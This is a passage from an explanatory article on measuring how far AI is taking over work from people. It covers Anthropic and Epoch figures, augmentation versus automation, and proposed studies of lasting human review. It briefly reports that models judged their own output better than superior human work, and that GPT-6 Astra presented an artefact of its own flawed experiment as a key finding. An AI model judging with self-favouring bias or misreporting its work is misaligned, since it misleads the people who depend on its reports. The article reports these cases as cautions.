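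The share that Claude led had been under 1 per cent in February. This is a very fast rise, but Anthropic's way of measuring it may exaggerate the change, because when most work is already collaborative, a modest improvement can move many tasks into the next category at once. Claude's role as judge is another reason for caution, since Epoch found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

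An AI can also lead a task without doing it alone. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes an earlier staff survey in which employees reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but most thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent.

Epoch set the most demanding test, counting a task as a success only if nobody had to fix the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October round with six models and 11 tasks, the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. One of those two, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers. This left 22 per cent of the runs without an answer, which GPT-6 Astra presented as a key finding about the models. Such an error could spoil an otherwise competent report, and a reader would need some expertise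 to notice it.

A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and still failed every task. Scores can therefore rise a long way before people are needed any less, and several tasks might then start to pass at around the same time.

Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step of one task and dropped it from the test. Dropping it makes sense if the aim is to find out what models still cannot do. But a test that drops each task once a model has mastered it will keep showing that models need people, no matter how many tasks the models have taken over.

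### Use outside the laboratories

AI companies are unusual workplaces. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a manager at an aviation software company said AI's share of its production code was 22 per cent, far below Anthropic's figure. Frequent use also does not necessarily mean much autonomy. A retail bank in the study used AI mainly to make suggestions, and its policy required a human in the loop for every AI system.

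Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on a task together, from automation, in which the user hands the task over. In March 2025, augmentation led by 57 per cent to 43. By September 2025, automation was slightly ahead, at 49 per cent to 47, but in January 2026 augmentation led again, at 52 per cent to 45.

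These figures do not fit a steady move toward autonomy, but they cover only conversations in Claude's own app. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, the September report classed 77 per cent of use as automation. As people give more long tasks to agents, the conversations that remain in the app may be those that need discussion. Augmentation could then make up a growing share of app use while automation grew overall.

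Users also have a practical reason to stay involved in longer work. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. But AI has become able to handle longer tasks over time, so this favours lasting involvement only if people keep giving it tasks at the edge of its ability.

### Findings that would separate the two views

The figures so far are consistent with both views. We would expect the share of AI-written code to rise whether human involvement was ending or shifting permanently to supervision.

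A better test would follow the same tasks through several generations of AI and record how often a person's changes improved the result. Suppose people improved 20 per cent of the results from one model, 10 per cent from the next and 5 per cent from the one after. If the rate kept falling toward zero, human involvement in those tasks would be temporary. If it stayed at 5 per cent through several more generations, something other than the models' technical skill would probably explain why people were still needed.

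Knowing why users correct AI systems would help to identify which human involvement will last. Corrections of faulty code should become rarer as models improve. But a user may also correct a model because she knew something she had never written down, or because she changed her mind about what she wanted, and better technical skill would not prevent either. Users of Claude Code reject many of its plans, so a company could begin by asking them why.

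Companies could also skip human review at random, for example on one in ten low-risk code changes, and count the faults that customers later find. If the unreviewed changes were no worse than the reviewed ones, the review was adding little. Nobody should run this experiment on missile warnings, where a single failure would be unacceptable. In that case, the choice between the two views depends mostly on how much risk people will accept.

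Researchers can also compare how many reviewers companies employ before and after a law changes. If companies dismiss their reviewers as soon as a legal requirement ends, the law was probably the main reason for employing them. The European Union has delayed its oversight rules, so researchers have time to record how many companies employ reviewers without being required to.

Anyone running such a study would have to decide which tasks to count. Anthropic's staff reported that 27 per cent of their work with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If people keep moving to new tasks as AI masters the old ones, their share of current work could stay the same for decades, even if each kind of help lasts only a few years. Basic chart-making at Epoch would be evidence that human involvement is temporary in a study that followed a fixed list of tasks, but a study of the tasks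 people still do would leave it out.
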